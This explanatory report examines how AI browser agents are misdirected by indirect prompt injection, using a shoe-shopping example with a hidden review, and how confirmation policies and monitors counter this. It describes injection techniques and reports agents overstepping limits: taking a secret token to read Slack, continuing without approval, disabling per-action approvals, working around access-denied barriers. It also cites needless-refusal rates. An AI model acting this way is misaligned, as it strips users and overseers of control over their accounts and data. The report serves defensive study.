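# Runtime monitoring and user confirmation for high-risk actions by AI browser agents

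## How browser agents act, and how web pages can misdirect them

A browser agent is an AI model that operates websites for a user. It reads pages, clicks, types and navigates, so the user can delegate a chore, such as booking a table or clearing an inbox, with a one-sentence request. OpenAI released an early one, Operator, as a research preview in January 2025. By early 2026, several companies offered agents built into the browser, including OpenAI (ChatGPT Atlas), Perplexity (Comet) and Google (Gemini in Chrome).

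Some agent actions are high-risk because they are hard to undo or expose sensitive information. Common examples are paying, deleting, sending a message and disclosing personal data. Developers therefore add safeguards that work during a session. Runtime monitoring software examines what the agent reads or is about to do. With user confirmation, the agent pauses and asks the person to approve or refuse a specific step. Both exist because agents make mistakes, and because anyone who can put text on a web page can try to steer the agent that reads it.

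Suppose a user asks a browser agent to buy running shoes for under $100 and email the receipt to a colleague. The user is signed in to the shop and to a webmail account. On the page for a promising pair, a stranger has posted a review containing instructions that a human shopper cannot see, telling the agent to change the delivery address and forward one of the user's private emails.

### The loop

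The model controls the browser only through an ordinary program. Google's *Computer Use*, a guide for developers, describes the program's work in four steps. The program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model replies with a proposed action, such as a click at certain coordinates or a line of text to type, and the program carries it out in the browser. The program then captures a new screenshot and the page's address and sends both to the model. The cycle repeats until the task is finished, an error occurs, or someone stops it.

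For the shoes, this might mean typing a search, setting a price filter, opening a product page, scrolling to the reviews to see whether the shoes run small, adding a pair to the basket, checking out, and then opening the webmail account to send the receipt. The model chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one, rather than following a sequence written in advance. This lets the agent use a shop it has never visited.

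A single step can also include several actions. OpenAI's current developer guide describes replies that contain an ordered list of actions, and for the GPT-6 Astra model it recommends having the model write a short script instead. A script can combine several actions with loops and conditions, so a safeguard that inspects each action may have to work out what the code will do.

*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents that parse a page's underlying structure (the Document Object Model, or DOM) from agents that look at screenshots, and from hybrids that do both. The method affects which hidden text can reach the model. Text that a page's styling hides from people may still be in the DOM. Screenshots leave that text out, but they can still contain hidden instructions. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, relays a demonstration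 by the browser maker Brave in which an image carried instructions too faint for the human eye. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents and found that every agent read text that the user would have had to scroll to see. Some also read hidden page elements, so a user who watches the screen does not see everything that the agent reads.

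### Instructions and page text in one stream

A shop's page contains text from many authors. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes trusted content, such as navigation and official product descriptions, from untrusted content, which an attacker may have written. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* that this distinction is often unclear in practice. An agent also can't skip all untrusted content, because it has to read the reviews if the user wants to know what buyers think of a pair of shoes.

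All of this text reaches the model in the same stream as the user's request. Developers put one marker before the user's words and another before material from a web page. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify the source of a text more by how it sounds than by its label. A model can therefore give a sentence in a review the same authority as the user's request if it reads like one.

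This lets an attacker use an injected command, which is an instruction planted in content the agent reads and meant to make it do something the user did not ask for. The research literature calls this attack indirect prompt injection. It is indirect because the attacker leaves text where the model will come across it instead of sending it to the model directly.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a web form and a database executes it as a command. Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection by keeping commands separate from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent safeguard. A model predicts the next token, roughly a fragment of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process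 separates instructions from data. In his example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV asking for approval, and the recruiter's CV-scoring system may act on it. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate the problem and should plan to limit the damage.

The loop makes this worse. Chow and colleagues observe that the untrusted text is in front of the model when it selects its next action. The text also stays there, because each choice draws on a context that includes past observations and actions, according to *SPIDES* (2026), a paper on controlling information flow in browser agents. A review that the agent read while comparing shoes can therefore still influence it at checkout, ten steps later, even if the checkout page is harmless.

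Developers set rules against this kind of misdirection. Under OpenAI's guide, nothing the agent reads on screen counts as the user's permission, and the user's instructions take precedence over on-screen content. These rules describe how agents should behave, and in the same guide OpenAI asks developers to apply controls in their own software as well as in the model's instructions.

An injected command also does not have to look like a command. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that early attacks could be as simple as editing a Wikipedia article to address visiting AI systems, but that as models became harder to fool, effective attacks came to resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. Shapira and colleagues built their attacks this way, presenting the planted text as helpful guidance for the task. In the shoe shop example,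 the review might describe the new address as a routine shipping correction, which would leave little for a filter that searches for suspicious phrases to detect.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (November 2025) reported that attackers had not yet significantly adopted prompt injection. By spring 2026, Google and Unit 42, the research group of security company Palo Alto Networks, had both published reports of injections found on live web pages. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) cites both.

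Chow and colleagues distinguish two goals an attacker can have. The first is to make the agent take actions that were never part of the task, which they call control-flow hijacking. The second is to spoil the task's outcome without changing its steps, for instance by getting the agent to buy a counterfeit. Forwarding a private email is clearly hijacking. Changing a delivery address is harder to classify, because checkout involves an address anyway. The attacker may only need to change a value in a form that the agent was going to submit, and each click can look like ordinary shopping.

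### Why logged-in accounts raise the stakes

Because the agent holds the user's access, the hidden review can cause it to send a parcel to a stranger and leak an email. If the agent could only read public pages, the review might at worst lead to a bad recommendation. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) lists what real products add to the basic loop: a browser profile that keeps logins alive between sessions, automatic entry of credentials, and routines for recovering from errors. With these features, an agent sends, posts and pays under the user's identity, and its actions look to the website like the user's own.

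Security researchers call this pattern the confused deputy, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. The reviewer has no access to the user's mailbox, but the agent does, so the reviewer only needs to get the agent to open it.

Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which stops a page from one site from reading or altering what the user has open from another. An agent that works across sites as the user does can carry information between them. In the least restrictive products that Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined, a hostile page could use a successful injection to get round the policy, and they conclude that the policy is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to injected commands. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of several such browsers by the security firm Trail of Bits,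 describes in general terms how data leaks. Outside text and private data from a logged-in site both enter the agent's context, and a later request sends the data out. The most obvious way is to send an email, but opening a link can be enough, since the link's address may contain the data. OpenAI's developer guide treats sensitive information as sent once the agent types it into a form.

How much is at risk depends on where the agent runs. Shapira and colleagues describe browser extensions that share the user's open tabs and active logins, agents that start a fresh browser on the user's own machine, and agents that run on a remote server with no access to the user's files or saved passwords. The last two start signed out, which removes much of the danger. But the agent needs a shop account and a mailbox for the shoe errand, and much of the danger returns once the user signs in.

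OpenAI's 2026 article divides an attack into a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). The review is the source, and the address form and "send" button are sinks. An attacker needs both a source and a sink, so a defender can target either one.

### Where the harm comes from

Hostile pages are not the only danger. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document published with that product, sorts the risks by who or what has gone wrong:

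- The user asks for something harmful, such as an illegal purchase.
- The model makes a harmful mistake on a legitimate request.
- The website is adversarial.

Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) uses nearly the same division. Companies deal with harmful requests mainly by training models to refuse them and by enforcing usage policies. From here on, this report discusses runtime monitoring and confirmation as ways to address the model's own errors and hostile pages, either of which can lead an agent to do something other than the reasonable task the user wanted.

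Browser agents can make mundane errors. When OpenAI tried Operator without its safeguards, the agent sent an email to the wrong recipient, removed labels from emails in bulk, and put the wrong date on a reminder to take medication. On the shoe errand, an agent might order the wrong size or send the receipt to a different colleague with the same first name. An agent can also overreach, pursuing the right goal by means the user never approved. For example, if it finds no suitable pair under $100, it might open a store credit account to get a discount. OpenAI says in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that it tests for unauthorized transactions, data loss, excessive access and the circumvention of controls.

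The categories overlap. Google's guide describes an agent that is shopping for a phone and comes across a scam offering a free one to anyone who completes a survey; the agent may well complete it. The page is dishonest to human visitors too, and falling for it is partly bad judgement. The distinction matters when choosing safeguards, because scanning pages for planted instructions does not help when an agent misreads an honest page. Pausing before an email is sent can catch a wrong recipient whatever caused the error.

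### Where a layer can step in

The loop offers three natural places to intervene, and each comes with different information.

A page monitor is a classifier that scans incoming content for injected commands. When the agent reads the product page, the monitor could flag the review before the model acts on it and any harm is done. But the monitor classifies the text alone and has no information about whether the agent would have obeyed it.

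An action check, which is either a fixed rule or a separate model, can allow or block an action the model proposes before the program executes it. The evidence is more concrete at this stage. For example, the agent may be about to forward an email that the user never mentioned. A changed delivery address is harder to judge, because people do send purchases to other addresses.

The remaining place to check an action is the confirmation request to the user. In Google's version of the loop, a safety system can mark a proposed action as "requires confirmation", and the program must then ask the user and drop the action if they refuse. The user has information that no classifier has, such as their own address. But they may be busy, and they can only judge what the request shows them.

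### Counting successes and failures

Suppose testers run the shoe errand 100 times. The review contains the hidden text in 20 runs, with four runs for each of five wordings, and the page is clean in the other 80. A page monitor raises an alarm in 16 of the hostile runs and 8 of the clean ones. With the monitor switched off, the agent carries out the attacker's goal in 5 of the 20 hostile runs, and three of the five wordings appear in those 5 runs.

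| Measure | Meaning | In this count |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of dangerous cases that the layer catches | 16 of 20, or 80% |
| Miss rate | Share of dangerous cases that it lets through | 4 of 20, or 20% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags | 8 of 80, or 10% |
| Attack success rate, per attempt | Share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal | 5 of 20, or 25% |
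| Attack success rate, per scenario | Share of attack scenarios in which it does so at least once within a set number of attempts | 3 of 5, or 60% |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, not the share of alarms that are false. In this example the rate is 10%, but 8 of the 24 alarms, or a third, are false. The same measures apply to confirmations. OpenAI's system card for Operator uses "recall" to mean the share of steps needing the user's approval at which the agent asked for it.

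An attack that the monitor misses can still fail, because the agent may ignore the planted text. Suppose the monitor misses four of 20 attacks, a miss rate of 20%, and stops every run it flags. If the agent obeys the planted text in only one of the four missed runs, the attack success rate per attempt is 5%, down from 25% without the monitor.

The two attack success rates in the table describe the same agent in the same 20 runs. Which one matters more depends on how many chances the attacker gets. An attacker with a single chance faces roughly the 25% rate, while one who can keep the review up for many shoppers' agents to read is closer to the 60% rate.

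## Which actions require the user's approval

The shoe errand may take dozens of clicks and keystrokes, hardly any of which could hurt anyone. A confirmation policy is a written set of rules for which actions need the user's confirmation, so the agent can do the rest without stopping.

### Sorting actions by severity and reversibility

Before releasing Operator, OpenAI reviewed the tasks that people might delegate and the actions that each task involves. It sorted both by how much they could harm the user or anyone else, and by how easily someone could reverse the result. For example, buying shoes is a task, and searching, going to the checkout and completing the purchase are actions within it. Unlike a mistaken search, a mistaken purchase causes inconvenience and frustration, which OpenAI considered enough to require a safeguard at that step.

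The severity of a mistake doesn't always match how hard it is to reverse. A typo in a sent email and a large transfer to the wrong person are both hard to take back, but only the transfer does serious damage. Many mistakes are easy to fix. When OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical prompts, it made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, 8 of which a user could have reversed within a few minutes. A user can usually retrieve a deleted message from the trash until someone empties it. Disclosing information, such as giving a stranger an address, is almost always irreversible.

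Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* published Operator's instructions, which security researcher Johann Rehberger had obtained. The agent had to ask the user before the final step of any task with external side effects, such as submitting a purchase, deleting something, sending a message or moving files. It was not to ask before intermediate steps, such as adding items to a cart. A user buying shoes would therefore be asked only when the order was ready to place.

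OpenAI prohibited some tasks altogether, including stock trades, banking transactions and other high-stakes decisions. The instructions also ruled out alcohol, weapons, gambling and song lyrics. Willison guesses that lyrics were included because the music industry is quick to sue.

Asking for approval at the final step works when the last click would cause most of the harm, as in most purchases. It works less well for forms, because a page's code can read text as the agent types it, before anyone presses "submit".

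### Four responses to a risky step

To confirm an action, the user only has to read and answer a short request. But the agent has to wait for the answer, so a purchase delegated before lunch may still be unfinished an hour later. Confirmation suits actions that the agent can prepare in full and the user can judge quickly, such as sending an email, where the user can spot a wrong recipient, but it protects the user only if they read the request.

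With a takeover, the agent hands the browser back and the user completes the step. This is more work for the user, but a card number or password does not have to pass through the model. Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot*, the help page for the agent in the Edge browser, says that users can take control of the tab to enter personal or payment details themselves, and that Copilot captures no screenshots after they stop the task. Takeover also suits steps that a website reserves for humans, which is why Operator left CAPTCHAs to the user. Sometimes other software can enter the credentials instead. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes an integration in which the password manager 1Password fills in a login without the credentials entering the model's context.

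Watch mode stops the agent on sensitive sites unless the user is actively viewing the page. Operator used it on email services, among others, pausing whenever the user became inactive or navigated away. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a catalogue of agents hosted at MIT, also records a watch mode for Operator's successor. This response takes the most time, since the user can't do much else while the agent works, and it removes much of the point of delegating. It helps on sites where any step could cause harm. An agent in a mailbox might paste a line from one message into a reply to another, without any obvious warning step such as clicking a "buy" button. However, a user who is active on the page may not be paying attention to what the agent does.

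Refusal suits actions that could cause a loss too large to risk on a single confirmation, such as transferring someone's savings. It needs no attention from the user, but anyone with a legitimate reason for the task must do all of it by hand. A cautious agent can also refuse harmless requests. On OpenAI's standard chat test for needless refusals, Operator avoided them 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on.

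### Triggers the browser enforces and triggers a model must recognise

A rule that requires approval before a payment works only if the system detects that a payment is about to happen. Ordinary code can detect some events, for example by comparing a page's address with a list. Other events require a model to detect them, such as when the next click will complete a purchase. Detection by a model is less secure because an injected command may mislead the model, but it can't stop the browser from checking a list.

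Google's Chrome uses both. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes three triggers:

- **Sensitive sites.** The browser checks addresses against a fixed list and requires a confirmation before the agent opens, for example, certain banking or medical sites.
- **Sign-in.** The agent asks before Chrome signs in to a site with Google Password Manager. The model has no direct access to the stored passwords.
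- **Consequential actions.** Before a payment, a message or a similar step, the agent tries to pause, and then either asks permission or has the user complete the step.

Parker writes that the agent "will require" a confirmation for items on the list, but only that it "will try to pause" for payments and messages. Chrome can enforce the first two triggers because it controls navigation and the password manager. It has no equivalent control over payments, since any shop can build its own checkout and label the final button however it likes.

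The enforced triggers might never fire in the shoe errand, because a shoe shop is unlikely to be on a list of banking and medical sites and the user is already signed in. Whether the agent asks before placing the order or sending the email would then depend on the model's judgement. In Parker's illustration of a shopping task, the agent stops at the payment page and offers the user a button to take over. Chrome also limits which sites an agent can reach and has a separate model vet its actions, so these defences could still block an attack if the agent fails to ask for confirmation.

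Lists are incomplete and crude. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of blocked sites probably misses some and asks users to report omissions. A rule that covers a bank's whole website will interrupt someone who only wants to check a branch's opening hours.

A browser can also remove a capability so that no one has to watch for its misuse. When Microsoft previewed its Edge agent in October 2025, it disabled downloads, stopped the agent from using saved form data and passwords, and blocked it from granting a site access to the camera. These limits apply however the model interprets the page. Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) combines them with checks that work only if they detect a problem, including a second model that looks for signs that the agent has drifted from its task.

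Developers can also write enforced rules for their own agents. OpenAI gives an example in which an agent fills in a visitor badge for someone called Mira. Before each action, the developer's code checks that the agent is either typing exactly "Mira" in the name field or clicking the button that creates the badge, and it rejects everything else. An attacker can make an agent under this rule do almost nothing else, but the developer can write the rule only because they know the whole form in advance, so nobody can write one like it for a shop that the agent has never visited.

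### From one trained policy to rules supplied as text

Until early 2026, OpenAI trained its computer-use models to follow a single confirmation policy. Operator's prompt also contained written rules, but the underlying behaviour came from training, so the policy was slow to change and the same for every developer.

With GPT-5.4 in March 2026, OpenAI trained the model to follow policies it receives as text. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a platform policy for high-risk actions, written by OpenAI, and a confirmation policy that developers can add in their instructions to the model. For instance, a company testing its own website with an agent might let it delete dummy records without asking, while a pharmacy might require approval for every change to a prescription.

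OpenAI's main reason was speed, since it can now correct a flaw in the policy by editing text. It also said the design could let users set their own rules, for example to make the agent stricter in some areas, but it did not offer this at launch.

Supplying the policy as text makes it easier to change but no more binding, because the model must still read the rule, recognise that it applies and stop.

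### Current rules in Claude, Comet and Edge

Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, combines site permissions with rules for actions. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In "Manually approve", Claude asks before each action or, in the older version of the side panel, asks the user to approve a plan that names the sites it will use. In "Automatically approve", an automated check reviews each action, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and prompts the user when needed. "Skip all approvals" turns off both the approval requests and the automated check.

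Users can also give Claude standing permission to act on a particular site. Some actions still need explicit approval in every mode:

- changing permission settings
- granting authorisations
- entering potentially sensitive information
- permanently deleting emails, files or messages

Other actions are prohibited even if the user permits them, including making purchases, creating accounts and trading investments. Claude can't open adult or pirated-content sites, and it asks before opening financial ones. Anthropic's permissions guide allows Claude to enter sensitive information with the user's approval, but one list in its safety article prohibits this.

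On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced in an update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that automated review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. This changed less for the browser extension, because the late-August version of Anthropic's guide already listed "Automatically approve" as the default in the newer side panel, which runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. In the clearest change to the action rules between August and November, Anthropic moved permanent deletion from the prohibited list to the list of actions that need explicit permission.

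The default has a large effect on which actions the user is asked to approve. Sending an email is not on Anthropic's list of actions that always need explicit permission. In "Manually approve", the user would normally see a request before Claude sent the shoe receipt, but in "Automatically approve" the email can go out without one if it passes the safety check. Anthropic advises users to watch closely, or switch back to manual approval, for work involving money, important files or messages sent in their name.

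Perplexity added a permission step to its Comet browser in November 2025. According to AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet Assistant adds advanced multitasking and user permission controls* (2025), the assistant needs approval before it clicks links or fills in forms. The Hans India's *Perplexity's Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* adds that it pauses again before logging in or making a purchase.

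Organisations that use Comet can set firmer limits. Morales explains in *Managing Comet Assistant permissions* that administrators can remove the "Always Allow" option, which lets the assistant act without confirmation. They can also give the assistant full control, read-only access or no access on each domain. These domain settings override the general one, so if an administrator switches the assistant off but leaves a domain on full control, the assistant still works on that domain.

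Edge users choose among three levels of site access for Copilot. At the "Light" level, Copilot works on most sites without asking. "Balanced", which Microsoft recommends, requires approval for unfamiliar sites, and "Strict" requires it for every site. Copilot also asks for the user's attention when it buys something, books a reservation, sends an email or deletes a calendar event. On higher-risk sites such as banks and email services, it asks the user to watch or take control. In Edge for Business, the agent can work only on approved sites, and Microsoft recommends starting with a short list (*Edge for Business presents the world's first secure enterprise AI browser*, 2025).

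Companies looking at much the same risks have reached different rules:

| Step | Operator, January 2025 | Gemini in Chrome, December 2025 | Edge, August 2026 | Claude in Chrome, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying something | Confirmation | Confirmation or takeover | User's attention | Prohibited |
| Using a bank's site | Transactions refused | Confirmation before opening listed sites | Watching or takeover | Permission before opening; transactions prohibited |
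| Sending an email | Confirmation, plus watch mode | Confirmation or takeover | User's attention; watching or takeover on email sites | Depends on the mode |

Some of this variety reflects differences between the products. Operator, for example, ran in a remote browser, while Claude in Chrome works in the user's own. But an action's severity and reversibility don't determine how much inconvenience is worth accepting, and a company that prohibits purchases judges this differently from one that asks the user to approve them.

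### The shoe errand under one policy

The sample policy that OpenAI offered developers in mid-2026 has three levels and is detailed enough to apply step by step. At the first level, the user must take over from the agent for the last step of changing a password and for getting past a browser's security warning. At the second, the agent must always ask for confirmation just before acting, even if the user requested the action at the start. At the third, clear permission in the original request is enough.

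On the shoe errand, the three levels work out as follows:

| Step | How the policy treats it | Does the agent ask? |
|---|---|---|
| Search, read reviews, fill the basket | Safe progress | No |
| Sign up for sale alerts in a pop-up | Subscribing to notifications | Yes |
| Sign in again if the session expires | Permission in the request can be enough | Yes, because the request did not mention it |
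| Type in a delivery address | Sending sensitive data | Yes, unless the user already approved that specific use |
| Place the order | Financial transaction | Yes |
| Email the receipt | Sending something on the user's behalf | Yes |

If the shop has the right address on file and nothing else goes wrong, the user answers two requests, one for the order and one for the email. OpenAI lets an agent combine several risky actions in one request if they are imminent and well defined. The email probably doesn't qualify while the order is pending, because the receipt does not exist yet.

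Under the policy, an agent that notices the suspicious instructions in the hidden review should stop and tell the user. If it misses them, it still must not enter an address that the user neither supplied nor authorised. It must also ask before typing contact details, placing the order or forwarding anything. The attacker would have to get past several rules, but the same model applies all of them after reading the attacker's text.

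### When the same click is safe in one task and harmful in another

Most of these rules name a type of action, but the type often doesn't determine whether the action is harmful. For example, an order sent to a new delivery address could be a gift or a theft, depending on whether the user wanted it sent there, and the page contains no reliable information about that.

Whether an action needs approval sometimes depends on where it sends data. In an example from Anthropic, an agent "pushes" code to an online store of files, which is routine if the store belongs to the user's team but a leak if it is public. Anthropic's automated check now looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the command runs. Similarly, opening a link is normally harmless for a browser agent, but OpenAI's sample policy counts it as sending data if the address contains sensitive information,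 so the agent has to inspect the address as well as the type of action.

Whether a site is relevant is harder to look up because it depends on the user's task. Microsoft illustrates its drift check with an approval request that pauses the agent because Wikipedia "might not be related to this action". Visiting Wikipedia would be unusual during a purchase but normal during homework. A strict check would repeatedly interrupt a student, while a lax one would let an injected command send a shopper's agent to any site the attacker chose.

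Instructions inside messages are perhaps the most awkward case, because following them is sometimes the whole task. Suppose a landlord emails a user to request a form and a copy of an identity card, and the user tells an agent to do what the email says. A scammer could request the same things. Operator had to confirm with the user before following instructions from an email or website. Anthropic's guide prohibits "completing instructions from emails or web content", which protects the user from the scammer but, read literally, also rules out the landlord's request. Confirmation lets the user approve the landlord's request and refuse the scammer's, provided that the user can tell from the confirmation prompt whose instructions the agent is about to follow.

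## Whether agents ask when they should

A user can refuse the scammer's request only if the agent asks about it. In many products, the model that does the task also decides when to ask, so confirmation can fail because the model never asks. On the shoe errand, the agent might place the order without asking, and the user would learn of it from the receipt.

### Why an agent might not ask

An agent first has to notice that its next step falls under the confirmation policy, which is hard if it misjudges what the step will do. For example, it might not realize that a shop's "Continue" button places the order. Agents also destroy things by accident, and an agent that mistakes the user's work for its own has no reason to ask before deleting it. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on long sessions in which the agent had to reverse its own changes and leave the user's alone. The model scored 0.53 out of 1 for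 preserving the user's work, compared with 0.18 and 0.08 for two earlier models.

An agent may also recognise a risky step but assume that the user has already approved it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most misaligned behaviour in coding to eagerness to finish the task, combined with a habit of treating anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. In one simulated task, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Without asking, Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI's monitor flagged only 34 of 54,218 replayed coding tasks (0.063%) for behaviour this severe or worse.

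After asking, the agent has to wait for the answer. The AI Agent Index notes that ChatGPT agent can sometimes continue if the user doesn't reply. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw something similar when it tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity challenges. OpenAI reports that Astra often tried to ask the user's permission for certain actions (81%), but sometimes went ahead (27%) after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, its reasoning identified the messages as automated. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it is unclear how far this behaviour would carry over to a real user.

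On a hostile page, one false belief can cause an agent both to take a harmful action and to fail to ask first. If a hidden review convinces the agent that a new delivery address is a routine shipping correction, the agent will enter the address and see no reason to ask for confirmation. An agent that asks reliably on honest pages may therefore be much less reliable on a page written to mislead it. OpenAI described Operator's confirmations and similar safeguards as "speed bumps" for attackers, which seems roughly accurate.

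OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists failing to get a confirmation as a risk, alongside ordinary mistakes. It lists two safeguards, confirmations and watch mode. Confirmations can catch an ordinary mistake, but they don't help if the agent fails to ask for one. Watch mode is then the only listed safeguard left, and it works only on sensitive sites and only if the user is paying attention.

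### What changes when software enforces the pause

The program that carries out the agent's clicks can also make it pause for confirmation, as Chrome does before the agent signs in with a stored password. The pause then doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but the program still has to detect the risky action, which is hard on an unfamiliar checkout page. Some products add a separate model that reviews proposed actions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes such a check for dots, its always-on agents, alongside rules that users can set. A reviewing model can make mistakes too, but it doesn't depend on the agent deciding to ask.

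An enforced pause also covers only the actions to which the developer attached it. An agent that can't submit a form without approval may try to send the same information by email. OpenAI tested how models respond to barriers that they should respect, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them without the outer safeguards that might have stopped the workaround.

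The agent may be able to turn off the pause for approval. In another of OpenAI's simulated tasks, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing software tests. Without asking first, Astra gave the helper every available action in the connected chat, code and task systems and turned off approval for individual actions. Anthropic requires Claude to always get explicit approval before changing permission settings, a rule aimed at this kind of step.

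### Operator's mistakes and the 90% figure

The earliest detailed figures come from Operator's launch in January 2025. Without safeguards, the model made 13 errors on 100 ordinary tasks. Five were hard to undo or possibly severe, including the misdated medication reminder and a wrong item in a food order. With so few cases, the true rate of such errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

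OpenAI then tested the model with its safeguards on 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action. Average recall was 92%. OpenAI wrote that its mitigations, mainly confirmations, had reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%.

OpenAI did not show how it arrived at a 90% reduction in risk, but the figure makes sense only if users catch nearly every mistake they are asked to confirm. A confirmation prevents harm when the agent asks and the user notices the problem, so the reduction in risk is roughly the recall multiplied by the share of those mistakes that users catch. With recall at 92%, users would have to catch about 98% of them to reduce the risk by 90%. If they caught half, the reduction would be 46%.

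The calculation also assumes that the agent asks as reliably when it is wrong as when it is right. That's plausible for errors such as picking the wrong Anna from the address book, because the agent can still recognize that it is about to send an email. But an agent that mistakes a "delete" button for an "archive" button may skip the request for that very reason. The 92% was measured on the agent, whereas the 90% is closer to an upper limit for a very attentive user.

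### Recall in later system cards

OpenAI kept measuring how often its agents asked:

| System | Published | General or overall rate | Financial transactions | High-stakes communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (GPT-4o) | January 2025 | 92% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Operator (o3) | May 2025 | 94% | 100% | Not reported |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |

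The general confirmation rate has changed little, but the tests used to measure it have changed. When OpenAI (2025) moved Operator to its o3 model, it reran the original test and reported an improvement from 92% to 94%. Two months later, in the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI reported 90.8% and 92.1% for the same two versions of Operator. A two-point difference between cards is therefore weak evidence of a real change. OpenAI also thought ChatGPT agent's 91.0% was an underestimate, because the test had wrongly counted many cases as failures.

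For GPT-5.4, OpenAI built a new version of the test and also ran it on older models. This comparison is more useful because GPT-5.4 was the first of them trained to follow a confirmation policy supplied as text. It scored the same as GPT-5.2 in all three categories, while GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, scored slightly lower, with 91% on general confirmations and 99% on the other two. Moving the policy into text apparently didn't make the model less reliable, but it didn't raise the general confirmation rate either.

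Payments are probably easier because they look alike, with a price, a card and a button that completes the purchase. General confirmations cover a more varied set of actions, and the agent missed 6% of them. At that rate, an agent that took two actions a day that needed one would miss a confirmation about every eight days, if real tasks resembled the test. Most of those misses would be harmless, since the agent usually does what the user wanted.

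The early evidence on disclosing private data is much more limited. OpenAI reviewed nine scenarios by hand for the o3 version of Operator and judged the remaining risk low. For ChatGPT agent, it tested eight tasks with a high risk of accidental sharing, and the agent passed all eight. But an agent that leaked data in one task out of ten would pass all eight 43% of the time.

### Astra with and without the policy

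For Astra, OpenAI measured whether anything went wrong, whereas recall shows only whether the agent asked. It gave agents tasks in realistic workplace applications, including email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales software. Each task could be completed safely but was designed to cause mistakes through ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. These difficulties differ from injected commands, so the results provide little evidence about resistance to an attacker.

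OpenAI ran the tasks with and without the confirmation policy in the model's instructions. Users get the version with the policy by default.

| Misaligned outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
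| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Security weakening | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some category rates are higher than the overall figure, so OpenAI must have calculated them on subsets of the tasks. "Data exfiltration" here means private information went somewhere it should not have, even if no one was trying to steal it.

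For Sol, the policy cut the overall rate by 57% and unauthorised transactions by 81%. The overall rate also fell for two other GPT-5.6 models, from 19.7% to 7.2% for Luna and from 13.5% to 5.7% for Terra. For Astra, it fell by only 0.4 percentage points.

The simplest explanation is that Astra had fewer errors left to prevent. OpenAI trained it to take care with consequential actions as well as to follow a policy, so it stays cautious when the policy text is removed. Even without a policy, Astra did better overall than Sol did with one.

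The remaining errors may also be hard to prevent with a written rule. Without the policy, the four models' rates of unauthorised transactions ranged from 6.8% to 38.0%. With it, the range narrowed to 4.3% to 7.4%, and Terra, at 4.6%, almost matched Astra. A possible explanation is that the policy mostly helps with purchases that a model recognises as purchases but would otherwise make without asking, and helps much less when the model wrongly believes that the user has authorised the payment. This is a guess, because OpenAI doesn't break down the remaining cases.

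In all four models, the policy did less to prevent data exfiltration than unauthorised transactions. It cut unauthorised transactions by more than 80% in each of the three GPT-5.6 models, but exfiltration by only 38% to 52%. In Astra, exfiltration rose from 4.3% to 4.5%. OpenAI gives no sample sizes or error margins for these rates, and a change that small could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that the policy had no visible effect on exfiltration in Astra.

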